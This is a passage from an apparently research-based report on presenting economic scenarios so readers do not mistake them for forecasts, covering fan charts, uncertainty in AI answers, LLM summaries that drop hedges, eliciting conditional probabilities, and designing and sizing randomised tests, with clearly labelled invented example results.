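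The researchers measured how closely people's forecasts for the last year matched the bank's forecast, which was the best anyone could make with the information available.

| Stage | Forecasts within half a percentage point of the bank's |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the bank's forecast | 65% |
| After seeing it | 90% |
| After the bank's forecast missed | 65% |
| After the bank's updated forecast | 84% |

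At first, people who saw the point forecast stayed slightly closer to it than people who saw the fan chart, by 0.03 percentage points. The fan chart helped when inflation came in far above the forecast and moved away from where the bank expected it to end up. In that case, people who had seen the fan chart were 0.25 points closer to the bank's view. McMahon and colleagues aptly compare this to insurance, because the benefit depended on bad luck. Across all misses, the type of chart made no significant difference, and the fan chart's advantage was no longer statistically detectable after the updated forecast.

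People were also far too sure of their own forecasts. When the researchers asked for a range that would "almost certainly include the true value", most people gave one narrower than 1.25 percentage points, the width of the range that contained the middle half of past inflation. A fan chart with a 90% band widened these ranges by about 0.12 points compared with the point forecast. This corrected only a small part of the overconfidence, since a range containing 90% of past inflation would be about 3 points wide if inflation had followed a bell curve. A fan chart with a 70% band had no clear effect at first.

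Showing uncertainty can also make people's own forecasts less accurate. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, Rholes and Petersen added a range of probabilities to a central bank's point projection. Participants made larger forecast errors, were less sure of their own forecasts and trusted the bank's projection less. Their lower confidence in their own forecasts may have been justified.

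None of this evidence is about scenarios. McMahon and colleagues say they did not explore scenario analysis in this version of the paper and leave it to future research. They seem to have collected some data on it, because the appendix lists questions about scenario charts. One asks whether the scenario's outcomes will definitely occur if the event happens, or are only most likely to. The published results also cover only 1,132 of the 1,875 chart readings that the design implies.

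In *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty*, McMahon (2025) reported from work in progress that members of the public found scenario charts more difficult and that such charts "can confuse", but that showing a scenario together with uncertainty helped. This is weak evidence because it comes from a remark on a slide, but it is the most direct available on this point.

The ministry could draw its forecast for the strait as a fan chart and the closure scenario as a separate line. It should not use the closure line as the edge of the fan, because that line has no stated probability. The ministry could also put a range around the closure line, but only with a label saying that the range applies if the strait closes.

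### Expressions of uncertainty in AI answers

A language model can also put uncertainty into words, either with a *hedge* such as "possibly" or by stating how confident it is. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on models that sound more certain than they should. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. On a seven-point scale, their confidence in those decisions averaged about 5.9 when the system reported high certainty and 5.6 when it reported low certainty. Explaining the uncertainty made no difference to their confidence.

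A useful hedge would make readers doubt wrong answers more than right ones, which is harder than making them more doubtful in general. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier work in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept an AI system's answers, but no more accurate.

Suppose, for example, that a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and that readers accept 90% of right and wrong answers alike. They accept 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a hedge on every answer cuts acceptance to 60%, they accept 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The hedge stops them from accepting six wrong answers but also makes them reject 24 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A ministry planning for a war might accept that tradeoff, but one deciding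 how many spare parts to store probably should not.

Where the warning appears also matters. A large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), compared marking uncertainty on individual words, on the relations between parts of an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often but no better at spotting its errors. Marking the relations or the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their final decisions. Marking the relations also led them to check outside sources less, perhaps because the answer seemed already checked. A simulation that colours each sentence by confidence could therefore discourage the official from phoning the car makers.

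Models also tend to leave out uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models gave their confidence as 94% on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites Jackson and colleagues (2025), who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If current models still do this, the most alarming simulations will be the least likely to come with a probability.

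These studies concern whether an AI system's answer is correct, not whether a scenario's condition will hold. A system could give a probability near 100% that unemployment would rise *if* the strait closed, without any evidence that the strait will close. Writing that unemployment "might possibly reach 9%" still leaves out the condition, and it makes a sound conditional finding look doubtful.

The same distinction helps decide which caveats to keep. The better answer about the strait is more than twice as long as the bad one, and a busy reader may skip some of it. The system should first cut the caveats that would fit any answer, such as the reminder that AI makes mistakes. If there is room for only one sentence, the system should keep the one with the condition and the 9%, and preferably add the expected 5%.

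### What OpenAI's rules ask for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. The rules listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog commentary on a 2025 version, include stating assumptions and expressing uncertainty. Both are guidelines, the kind of rule that users and developers can most easily override. A ministry that asks for "just the number" may therefore get the number without the assumptions behind it.

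In the examples in the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) favours short, specific warnings. It asks for a "concise disclaimer" on medical, legal and financial advice. When a user reports dizziness on standing, the good answer names the typical cause, says that there are many others, and explains when to see a doctor. The bad answer states one diagnosis as fact. When a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, the good answer offers to prepare an optimistic and a pessimistic case, while the bad answer only declines to advise.

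In the strait scenario, these examples would rule out both stating flatly that unemployment will reach 9% and refusing to discuss it. The bull and bear case is a less helpful model because it is another pair of best and worst outcomes. A system that offers such a pair should also say what it expects to happen, or say that it doesn't know.

A published rule does not show that models follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure how well models follow such rules. A ministry could write similar test questions about closures and check whether each answer keeps the condition.

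### Keeping the condition when the answer moves

In a conversation, the condition can disappear because the user stops mentioning it. Suppose the official reads the good answer, asks two questions about car plants, and then asks how many unemployed people the ministry should budget for next year. If the country has a workforce of 20 million, a system still working within the scenario multiplies by 9% and answers 1.8 million. The arithmetic is right, but the official is now asking what to plan for rather than what would happen in the scenario.

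When the official's questions turn from the scenario to the real future, the system should return to the expected case. It could reply that the ministry should expect about 1 million unemployed people, and that the figure could reach about 1.8 million if the strait closed for six months. The official can then budget for 1 million and decide separately how much to hold in reserve. While the user is plainly still discussing the closure, the system can leave out the condition that the strait closes, since repeating it in every reply would be tiresome. It should state the condition again whenever a question concerns the real future, or when the user asks for text to send to someone else.

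Summaries are riskier because a language model often writes them and nobody compares them with the original. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models on 1,200 medical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". The models either summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it for the patient. Without instructions to preserve uncertainty, they kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time, and turned about two in five of the uncertain or negative statements that the study tracked into definite ones. Adding such instructions did not fully prevent this.

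The figures are rough because a program labelled the phrases, and human reviewers judged its labels correct 82% of the time. The models included smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may do better. Still, changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" is very similar to changing "if the strait closed" to "when the strait closes".

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening the transcripts of Japanese health videos mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones were more often kept. Health videos are very different from ministry briefings, but the finding suggests writing "if the strait closed for six months" rather than "let's imagine for a moment that the strait is shut", because the more formal wording may be more likely to remain when the text is shortened.

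A bad one-line summary of the simulation would be "Strait closure to push unemployment to 9%". A good one is "Unemployment could reach 9% if the strait closed for six months; 5% expected", which is only a few words longer and includes both figures. The system can write this line at the top of its answer, so that anyone in a hurry has a safe sentence to copy. A second model can check any later summary against the original. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a suitable question in its checklist for judging summaries: does the summary present as certain something that the source made uncertain or conditional?

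When someone copies a chart onto a slide without its caption, the condition stated in the caption is lost. Bruine de Bruin, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Improving figures for climate change communications*, note that the media share IPCC figures without their captions. The researchers interviewed 20 policymakers and practitioners, 12 of whom said that they looked at the figures before deciding what to read in a report. Participants rated one of the study's three draft figures no easier to understand with its caption than without it, though such ratings are weaker evidence than a test of what they understood. They wanted one main message per figure, with clear titles and labels.

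Suppose the ministry's slide has a chart headed "Unemployment outlook", with one line rising to 8.6% and the word "scenario" in a footnote. The ministry should change the heading to "Unemployment if the strait closed for six months, compared with the forecast" and add the forecast as a second line. It should label the lines directly, as "strait open (forecast)" and "strait closed for six months (one simulated case)", because these labels are less likely to be cropped out than a separate key. The vertical axis should show unemployment, so that higher means worse. *The perils of counter-intuitive design in IPCC graphics* (van den Broek, 2020) recommends that convention because of the IPCC heat chart that many decision makers misread.

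## Measuring what a reader believes

The ministry's clearer chart is an improvement only if it leaves people with the right beliefs. To check this, the ministry has to ask readers for probabilities. Asking whether the chart showed a forecast isn't enough, because an official can reply that it was only a scenario and still plan for 8.6% unemployment. A wrong answer doesn't prove much either, since reporters called the Bank of England's Brexit scenarios forecasts while still stating the condition attached to them.

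### Four questions

For one scenario and one outcome, four questions are enough:

- What are the chances that the strait will close for at least 30 days next year?
- Suppose it does close. In that case, what are the chances that unemployment will pass 8%?
- Suppose it doesn't close. In that case, what are the chances that unemployment will pass 8%?
- Taking everything into account, what are the chances that unemployment will pass 8% next year?

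A reader who answers 10%, 60% and 5% to the first three questions should say 10.5% overall, as in the table of a thousand futures. This check compares the reader's answers with one another, so it doesn't require knowing the true chance of a closure.

People can answer such questions consistently, at least about their own lives. Hudomiet, Hurd and Rohwedder (2020), in *The Causal Effects of Wages, Wealth, and Health on Retirement*, asked Americans aged 50 to 69 how likely they were to work after 70, to be in good health by then, and to work if their health was good and if it was bad. The answers to the health questions implied an average 29.1% chance of working after 70, close to the average of 28.6% when people were asked for that chance directly. In *SeaTE*, a similar study, the probabilities older workers gave for working in different states of health predicted whether they later worked.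 A closed strait is less familiar than one's own retirement, so the ministry's readers may be less consistent.

People answer badly when asked for the chance that two things both happen, such as the strait closing *and* unemployment passing 8%. When Hudomiet and colleagues asked for the chance of being both healthy and at work, people gave about the same figure as for the chance of working if healthy. About a fifth of the overall probabilities calculated from these answers came to 100% or more.

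People also make the opposite mistake, giving the probability that both things are true when asked how likely one is if the other is true. Pfeifer and Tulkki (2017), in *Abductive, Causal, and Counterfactual Conditionals Under Incomplete Probabilistic Knowledge*, showed 80 Helsinki students sets of six items, such as the sides of a die, and asked how sure they could be that if the figure on top was a circle, it was black. The sensible answer is the share of circles that are black. About 30% of answers to such questions instead matched the share of all six sides that were black circles. A reader who did this with the strait would answer 6% and mean 60%. The wording "Suppose it does close. In that case ..." follows Hudomiet and colleagues, and is probably safer than a single "if" sentence.

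The question must also describe the same closure as the simulation. If the closure lasts six months in the simulation and 30 days in the question, a reader who answers 40% instead of 60% may simply have allowed for shorter closures.

Readers may add their own details to a scenario, which Hudomiet and colleagues call the *fill-in problem*. They asked people how a 20% change in pay would affect their chances of working after 70. The average effect was 9.4 percentage points when the question attributed the change to a new tax law, but only about 3 points when people were just asked to imagine earning 20% more or less, perhaps because some also imagined a different job.

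When readers answer the question about the strait, some of the assumptions they add are harmless. A reader may assume that only a war would close the strait, and that a war would also lead to job losses in other ways. Those losses belong in the answer because they would count towards actual unemployment too. The ministry should therefore not add "and nothing else changes" to the question, because that wording is right for a study of what the closure alone causes.

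### How far a reader has dropped the condition

Suppose a reader gives the same 10%, 60% and 5%, but says 30% overall. Someone who had dropped the condition completely would say 60%. This reader has moved

(30 − 10.5) ÷ (60 − 10.5) = 0.39, or 39%

of the way there. Put differently, 30% would be the right overall answer for someone who thought the closure about 45% likely. The reader says 10% when asked about the closure and then reasons as if it were 45%.

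This ratio is an illustration and has not been validated. It becomes unreliable when the condition makes little difference to the outcome. A reader who answers 10%, 12% and 8% should say 8.4% overall. If the reader rounds that to 10%, the ratio is 1.6 ÷ 3.6, or 44%, which is higher than for the reader who said 30%, although the only mistake was rounding. Misreading the "if" question can distort the ratio even more. A reader who believes 60% but answers 6%, and correctly says 10.5% overall, gets a ratio of 600%.

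An answer of 50% often means "I don't know". Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, attribute the surplus of 50s in surveys to people who are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty" rather than an actual probability. If a reader answers 50% overall for this reason, the ratio is 80%. If the reader answers 50% for the closure and 30% overall, the ratio is slightly below zero and a real mistake may go unnoticed. The ministry should include a "don't know" option, as Hudomiet and colleagues did. Up to about 10% of their respondents chose it on some questions.

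The ratio can also fall far outside 0 to 100% without rounding or misreading. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) discusses an experiment by Tversky and Shafir about buying a holiday in Hawaii after an exam. The probability of buying was 0.54 for people who had passed, 0.57 for people who had failed, and 0.32 for people who didn't know their result. The last figure should lie between the other two. One explanation is that uncertainty makes it harder to think through what each result would mean. Forecasts may behave differently from choices, but an official who can't tell whether the strait will close might also give an overall answer below both conditional ones. The ministry should report such answers unchanged, since they reflect a mistake other than dropping the condition.

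Even careful readers give inconsistent probabilities. In *A model of conditional probability judgment*, Costello and Watts (2016) asked 60 students in Dublin about pairs of weather events, such as cold and rain, without showing them any scenario. The gap between the overall probability a student stated and the one implied by their other answers averaged about two points or less, but its standard deviation was about 20 points. In the strait example, a 20-point gap gives a ratio of 40%, so one reader's 39% could easily be noise.

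Results are clearer for groups than for individual readers. The ministry should average the readers' gaps, average their distances from the implied answer to full dropping, and then divide the first average by the second. If it averaged the individual ratios instead, a few extreme ones, like the 600% above, could distort the result. The ministry also needs answers from people who did not read the scenario, to see how large the gap is without it.

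### When the scenario itself seems too likely

A reader can hold consistent beliefs and still have read the scenario as a prediction. The four readers below agree on what a closure would do.

| Reader | Chance of closure | Unemployment above 8% if closed | If open | Overall, implied | Overall, stated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the condition | 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0% |
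| Partly drops it | 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% | 30% | 39% |
| Drops it completely | 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% | 60% | 100% |
| Thinks a closure is likely | 45% | 60% | 5% | about 30% | 30% | about 0% |

Two of these readers put the probability of high unemployment at 30%, but they need different help. The reader who thinks a closure is 10% likely needs to see the condition next to the number. The reader who thinks a closure is 45% likely has already taken the condition into account, but needs to know that the strait has closed in only 4 of the past 40 years and that someone picked this scenario for its severity.

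The four questions don't identify a reader who treats a set of scenarios as the full range of what could happen. That requires another question, such as how likely unemployment is to end up outside the 7.4% to 9.9% range of the ministry's three closure scenarios. Since the strait will probably stay open, the answer should be well above 50%.

A high estimate of the chance of a closure doesn't prove that the scenario misled the reader. Costello and Watts think that people estimate probabilities by sampling their memories and sometimes misread what they find, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. At the error rate that fitted their students' answers, an event with a true probability of 10% would get an average estimate of about 29%. If the same is true of estimates about straits, people would overestimate the chance of an unlikely closure even before reading the scenario.

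Comparing readers with non-readers solves that problem, but readers may have good reason to raise their estimate. The scenario may mention a naval build-up they hadn't heard of, or they may reason that a ministry wouldn't pay for a simulation without some private warning. To tell misreading from a justified update, the ministry has to make sure the scenario contains no evidence about whether the strait will close.

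A study could measure how far readers treat a scenario as a forecast by writing two opposed scenarios, one in which a strait closes and one in which it stays open and trade grows. All readers first get the same page of facts, which covers past closures, the current political situation, and the simulated unemployment figures for both cases. A computer then gives each reader one of the two stories at random, and tells the reader that the choice was random. Both groups therefore have the same information about the real strait. If those who read about a closure put its chance at 18% on average and the others say 11%, the seven-point difference is misreading, provided the groups are large enough to rule out luck.

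The page of facts has to include the causal steps as well as the numbers. Otherwise the story about a closure might remind readers that factories run out of parts, and they would be right to change their answers about unemployment. Readers must also believe that their story was chosen at random, so it helps to ask them afterwards why they think they got it. Because this design removes the new information that a real scenario might contain, it measures only the misreading, not how much readers would learn from the simulation as the ministry would normally publish it.

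A number can move beliefs even when it carries no information. In *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025) asked people whether a quantity, such as the average household's yearly donation to charity, was higher or lower than a randomly chosen figure. They then asked for people's own estimates, which moved towards that figure. This effect is called *anchoring*, and a review by Haaland, König and colleagues lists it among the difficulties of measuring beliefs. A figure of 8.6% in a scenario could have the same effect, even on a reader who fully understood the condition. Giving both groups the same figures on the page of facts reduces the problem, as does asking some questions on a different scale from the scenario's.

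Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues still found an anchoring effect in a follow-up that began five days after the original survey had closed. Researchers have often treated anchoring as short-lived and relied on a later survey to exclude it, but that delay may not be enough. A belief that a reader still holds at the following week's budget meeting may come from anchoring rather than learning.

### Asking before and after, or only after

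Asking the same people before and after they read the simulation shows how much each person's belief changed. If the official whose justified update was from 6.5% to 10.5% says 30% after reading, 4 points of the 23.5-point rise are justified and 19.5 are a mistake. This assumes that the simulation deserves the official's trust. The questions can show whether a person's answers are consistent with each other, but not whether an answer such as 60% is right.

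Researchers usually worry that people who are asked twice may guess what the study is looking for, or stick to their original answers to seem consistent, though some studies suggest that these effects are small. A more specific danger here is that the questions could correct the mistake they are supposed to measure, because someone who has just answered separately for an open and a closed strait has practised keeping the condition in mind. A preliminary question had a similar effect on the students in Tversky and Kahneman's health survey.

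For the same reason, the ministry should ask about the overall chance first after the scenario, before any question that mentions the closure. If it also wants a baseline, it can ask readers for only the overall chance before they read the scenario. This would show how much each reader's estimate changed, but not how much of the change was justified and how much was mistaken. To separate the two, the ministry could ask a different group all four questions beforehand.

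Questions asked only straight after reading may also miss later changes. In an experiment by Roth and Wohlfart, people who saw a professional forecast about a recession moved their own estimates about 32% of the way towards it, but two weeks later the figure was 13%. A condition may not fade at the same rate as a number. The Reserve Bank of Australia's experience suggests that the number lasts longer, so it would be useful to repeat the question about the overall chance after a week or two.

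### Paying for accuracy

Economists often pay people for accurate answers, using a *scoring rule* that turns a stated probability and the actual result into a payment. A rule is *proper* if people earn most, on average, by stating what they really believe. The standard example is the quadratic scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. Suppose it pays €10 minus €10 times the squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if unemployment passes 8% and 0 if it doesn't. A reader who believes 10.5% and says so expects to earn

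10 − 10 × (0.105 × 0.895² + 0.895 × 0.105²) = €9.06.

A reader who says 30% instead earns €8.68 on average. That is only 38 cents less than the honest answer would earn, despite an exaggeration of almost 20 points, so the payment gives the reader little reason to think harder.

The quadratic rule also gives cautious people a reason to say 50%. The honest reader has a 10.5% chance of earning only €1.99, whereas anyone who says 50% gets €7.50 whatever happens. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, considers this flaw serious enough to recommend replacing the rule with a menu of choices. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* instead proposes giving participants a fixed prize if their error is smaller than a randomly drawn number, and a smaller prize otherwise. Accuracy then raises the chance of winning the larger prize without changing its size, so a cautious person no longer gains by hedging.

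The binarized rule works in theory, but people seem to misunderstand it. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found that telling people how the rule rewarded them made their answers less truthful and pulled them towards the middle of the scale. In an earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), more than 40% of answers were wrong when people had full information about the incentives, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when they did not see the numbers behind the payments. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the middle, but it reuses the original data, so it only checks the analysis.

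In the strait case, a pull towards the middle would be especially harmful because it would raise a true 10.5% towards 50%, and that rise would look exactly like the effect of dropping the condition.

Paying people for accurate answers may not be worth the trouble. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) compared two ways of doing this with a flat fee and found no difference in average accuracy when the researchers had given participants the probabilities they were supposed to report. The flat fee was also the quickest. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* that methods that pay for accuracy took significantly more mental effort than simply asking. Paying for accuracy does seem to help with political questions, where some people give the answer that suits their party.

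The ministry also can't score an answer about what would happen after a closure unless the strait closes, which would take about ten years on average at a 10% chance per year. For most tests of scenarios, it is better to pay readers a flat fee and simply ask them to answer honestly.

### Percentages, counts and budgets

Readers can answer in percentages or in counts, such as "105 out of 1,000". Counts make it easier to express small probabilities without rounding, and they reduced the conjunction error in Tversky and Kahneman's health survey. This makes them useful for explaining a scenario, but using them in a test could correct the reader's mistake before the ministry has seen it. The question about the overall chance should use percentages if the official's own briefings do. A verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" is a useful addition because a number in the scenario can't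 anchor it directly, but it can't replace the percentages, since people mean different things by "unlikely".

The ministry also cares about how officials act on their beliefs. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy advises researchers who want to predict one specific decision about risk to present people with that decision, because preferences measured in one setting often barely predict behaviour in another. The ministry could ask officials to divide €100 million between a fund for laid-off workers, which is useful only if unemployment passes 8%, and road repairs, which are useful either way.

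No division of the money is correct for everyone. A cautious official may reasonably put €40 million into the fund as insurance while believing that high unemployment is only 10.5% likely. The amounts become informative when the ministry compares groups randomly assigned to read different scenarios. They are more informative when combined with answers to the four questions, which can separate caution from a belief that high unemployment is likely.

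A yes-or-no decision can distinguish two beliefs only if its threshold lies between them. The €2 million reserve of spare parts pays for itself if the yearly chance of closure is above 2%, so an official who puts that chance at 10% and one who puts it at 45% should both buy it. If the reserve cost €25 million and saved the same €100 million, the threshold would be 25%, and only the second official should buy it.

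Decisions usually change less than beliefs do. In one experiment by Alesina and colleagues, information about social mobility raised people's estimates of the chance of staying poor by 9.7 percentage points but had almost no average effect on the policies they supported. So officials may have misread a scenario even if it leaves the budget unchanged.

The anchoring method can show whether the belief affects the budget. Before dividing the money, each official says whether the chance of a closure is higher or lower than a randomly chosen figure, either 5% or 40%. Suppose the higher figure raises officials' average estimate of that chance by 10 percentage points and their average spending on the fund by €5 million. If the figure affects spending only by changing the estimate, each percentage point added to the estimate adds about €500,000 to the fund.

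## Testing whether the framing changes belief

The ministry can use the belief questions to find out whether readers of its simulation have dropped the condition, but not whether a better framing would have prevented it. People who choose to read a longer, better-framed version may be more careful to begin with. The ministry therefore has to assign versions at random, so that any differences between the groups, other than what they read, are due to chance.

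### Building the test

The ministry should start by choosing one framing and the error it should reduce. Suppose it chooses the better answer about the strait, which puts the condition in the same sentence as the 9% and gives the expected 5%. This framing is meant to stop readers from dropping the condition, so the main measure is the overall chance they give that unemployment will pass 8%. If the ministry were instead testing a note explaining that someone had asked for a severe case, the main measure would be how likely readers think a closure is.

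All readers first see the same background page. It says that the strait has closed in 4 of the past 40 years, that winter storms have closed the main port in 10 of those years, and that the ministry expects unemployment of about 5%. What they read next depends on their group.

| Group | What it reads after the background page |
|---|---|
| No scenario | Nothing |
| List | The simulation's steps and figures as bullet points, with the condition |
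| Bare scenario | The same steps and figures as a story |
| Label | The story, plus "this is a scenario, not a forecast" |
| Full framing | The story, rewritten like the better answer |

Comparing the list group with the no-scenario group shows how much people learn from the simulation's content. Comparing the bare scenario with the list shows what the story adds to the same facts, and comparing it with either framed version shows whether the framing helps. Without the background page, only the full framing would include the forecast, and the ministry could not tell whether the wording or the forecast had made the difference. The page probably makes the framing look less useful than it would be in practice, where most readers would not have seen the forecast elsewhere.

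Officials may object to being in a control group that gets no scenario. Jung, Mongelli and Scherf (2025), in *ECB visitors*, avoided this problem in an experiment with 5,000 visitors to the European Central Bank. Their control groups also heard a lecture, but answered the final questions before it rather than after. The ministry could likewise question its control group first and then give them the simulation.

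Before collecting answers, the ministry should publicly register the main measure, the main comparison, the number of readers, and the reasons for excluding anyone. Otherwise it could try several measures and report whichever favours the new framing. For *Lost in Transmission*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2024) registered a test of how information changes as people pass it on. They listed one hypothesis, that speech distorts information about a message's reliability more than information about the level of a variable, and described two linked experiments, one for the people who pass messages on and one for their listeners.

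Recruiting officials is the hardest step. For *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) emailed 227,721 local government employees in the United States, and 1,713 (0.7%) took part. Personal contact works better. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) got answers from about a third of the people they could approach at development workshops, but from 10% of the past participants they emailed.

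The ministry should ask the belief questions right after people read the scenario and again later. In *Communication as policy and firm uncertainty*, Akarsu, Karahan and Torun gave about 1,400 Turkish firms an inflation forecast, an inflation target or no information, and followed them for four months. The information made firms less uncertain about the economy, but most of this effect had faded after two months. The effect of a framing could fade faster or more slowly, so follow-ups after one and three months would be sensible. If people are not told which version they read until the follow-ups are over, the scenario should concern something outside their own work, so that nobody sets a real budget based on a mistaken belief in the meantime.

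### The person who hears about it second-hand

A minister may hear about the simulation from the official without ever reading it. To test this case, the ministry can have each reader brief someone who has not seen the text, then ask that person the same questions.

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, tested this online with more than 5,000 people. Some listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. The researchers varied whether the forecast predicted a rise or a fall, and whether the speaker sounded reliable. Other participants heard either the original or a retold version.

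Among people who heard the original messages, switching from a low forecast to a high one moved beliefs about the forecast's level by 1.37 standard deviations. Among those who heard retold versions, the same switch moved beliefs by 0.88 standard deviations, about a third less. Switching from an unreliable speaker to a reliable one moved beliefs about reliability by 1.18 standard deviations among people who heard the originals but only 0.12 among those who heard retold versions, about 90% less. Only about a third of the retold messages mentioned reliability.

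When asked afterwards, the people retelling the forecasts remembered how reliable the forecasts were and considered reliability as important as the prediction. It hadn't come to mind while they were speaking. An on-screen reminder to mention both eliminated the difference between how much information was lost about each.

A condition differs from a sign of reliability, and readers may remember it more easily because it is part of the story. But the remedy takes little effort. The ministry could add the question "What has to happen first?" to its briefing template and test the template as a separate framing.

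### How many readers

The ministry first has to decide how small a difference it wants to detect. Suppose that readers' answers about the overall chance have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and that a framing is worth adopting if it changes the average by 5 points. The ministry accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really is 5 points. Each group then needs

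2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 5² = 392 people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The number of people needed rises with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many.

The ministry needs fewer readers if it asks them for the overall chance before they read anything, because it can then allow for those who were already pessimistic. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.6, the number needed falls from 392 to 392 × (1 − 0.6²), or about 251.

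| Difference to detect | People per group | With an earlier answer correlating 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,089 | 697 |
| 5 points | 392 | 251 |
| 10 points | 98 | 63 |

The earlier question could itself change how people read the scenario. In 2021, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston recommended asking both before and after whenever possible. The paper *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all using convenience samples of people with a fair amount of survey experience, so officials may react differently. The ministry can check by asking only a random half of each group the earlier question and comparing the two halves.

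All of these figures are for one comparison. If the ministry registers three and divides the 5% risk of a false alarm equally among them, it needs about 523 people per group without an earlier answer. If it assigns whole teams to a version because colleagues talk to each other, it needs more again. With teams of 20 whose members' answers have a correlation of 0.05, the 392 becomes

392 × (1 + 19 × 0.05) = 764.

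Few ministries can find that many officials. With 110, the number of decision makers in the survey by Fischer and colleagues, two groups of 55 could reliably detect only a difference of about

2.8 × 25 × √(2 ÷ 55) = 13 points.

A test that size could detect a framing that works very well, but a non-significant result would not rule out an improvement in beliefs of 5 or even 10 points.

The study needs fewer officials if each one reads two scenarios, one bare and one framed. If officials' two answers have a correlation of 0.6, about 157 officials would be enough to detect a 5-point difference, compared with 784 split between two groups. But an official who reads the framed scenario first may learn to look for the condition in the bare one, so the ministry should randomise the order and check whether the results hold for the scenario each person read first.

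### Reading the results

The results below are invented for a hypothetical test in which 400 people read each version and the ministry added a sixth group, whose story has a warning after every paragraph. The second column gives the share of readers who correctly said the text described a scenario. The other columns give average probabilities.

| Group | Called it a scenario | Strait closes | Unemployment above 8% if it closes | Above 8% overall, implied | Above 8% overall, stated | Storm closes port |
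|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario | – | 15% | 30% | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| List | 80% | 15% | 55% | 15% | 20% | 27% |
| Bare scenario | 55% | 17% | 57% | 16% | 32% | 27% |
| Label | 90% | 17% | 57% | 16% | 31% | 26% |
| Full framing | 85% | 15% | 56% | 15% | 22% | 27% |
| Repeated warnings | 93% | 10% | 32% | 9% | 14% | 16% |

People who read the list put the overall chance four points higher than people who read no scenario. That increase is justified if the simulation deserves trust, because they had learned that a closure would do more damage than they thought. People who read the same facts as a story put the chance another 12 points higher. They hardly raised their estimate of how likely a closure was, so most of those 12 points come from ignoring that the outcome depended on a closure.

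The label raised the share of readers who called the text a scenario from 55% to 90% (second column), but lowered the overall chance by only one point. The 95% interval for that change runs from a rise of about 2.5 points to a fall of about 4.5. The label may have helped a little, but probably by less than the 5 points the ministry had decided it needed. If the ministry had tested only whether readers recognised a scenario, it would have adopted the label.

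The full framing lowered the overall chance readers gave by 10 points (interval about 6.5 to 13.5). Those readers still gave a 56% chance of high unemployment if the strait closed, so they had kept what they could learn from the simulation.

The version with repeated warnings produced the lowest estimate of the overall chance, so a ministry that wanted only to reduce alarm might choose it. But the warnings made readers doubt even a well-documented risk that the scenario did not mention. They put the chance of a storm closing the port at 16%, although they had read that storms closed it in a quarter of the past 40 years. They put the chance of high unemployment after a closure at 32%, about the same as people who had never seen the simulation. Their overall estimate was close to the correct one only because excessive doubt cancelled out the usual exaggeration.

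The ministry also followed up three of the groups, again with invented results for the overall chance.

| Group | Readers, at once | Readers, after four weeks | People they briefed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare scenario | 32% | 31% | 38% |
| Label | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Full framing | 22% | 26% | 35% |

The full framing's advantage over the bare scenario shrinks from 10 points to 5 after four weeks, and is 3 points among the people whom readers briefed. Even with 400 of these people in each group, a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The ministry should keep the framing for its direct readers and next work on improving how they brief others, for example by testing the briefing template.

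Dropout can also distort the follow-up averages. If 100 people in each group fail to answer after four weeks, and careless readers are the most likely to drop out, every version's results will seem to have improved with time. The ministry should compare the first answers of people who stayed with those of people who left.

### Experiments on real policymakers

Three experiments on policymakers show what such a test would involve, although none of them used a "not a forecast" label.

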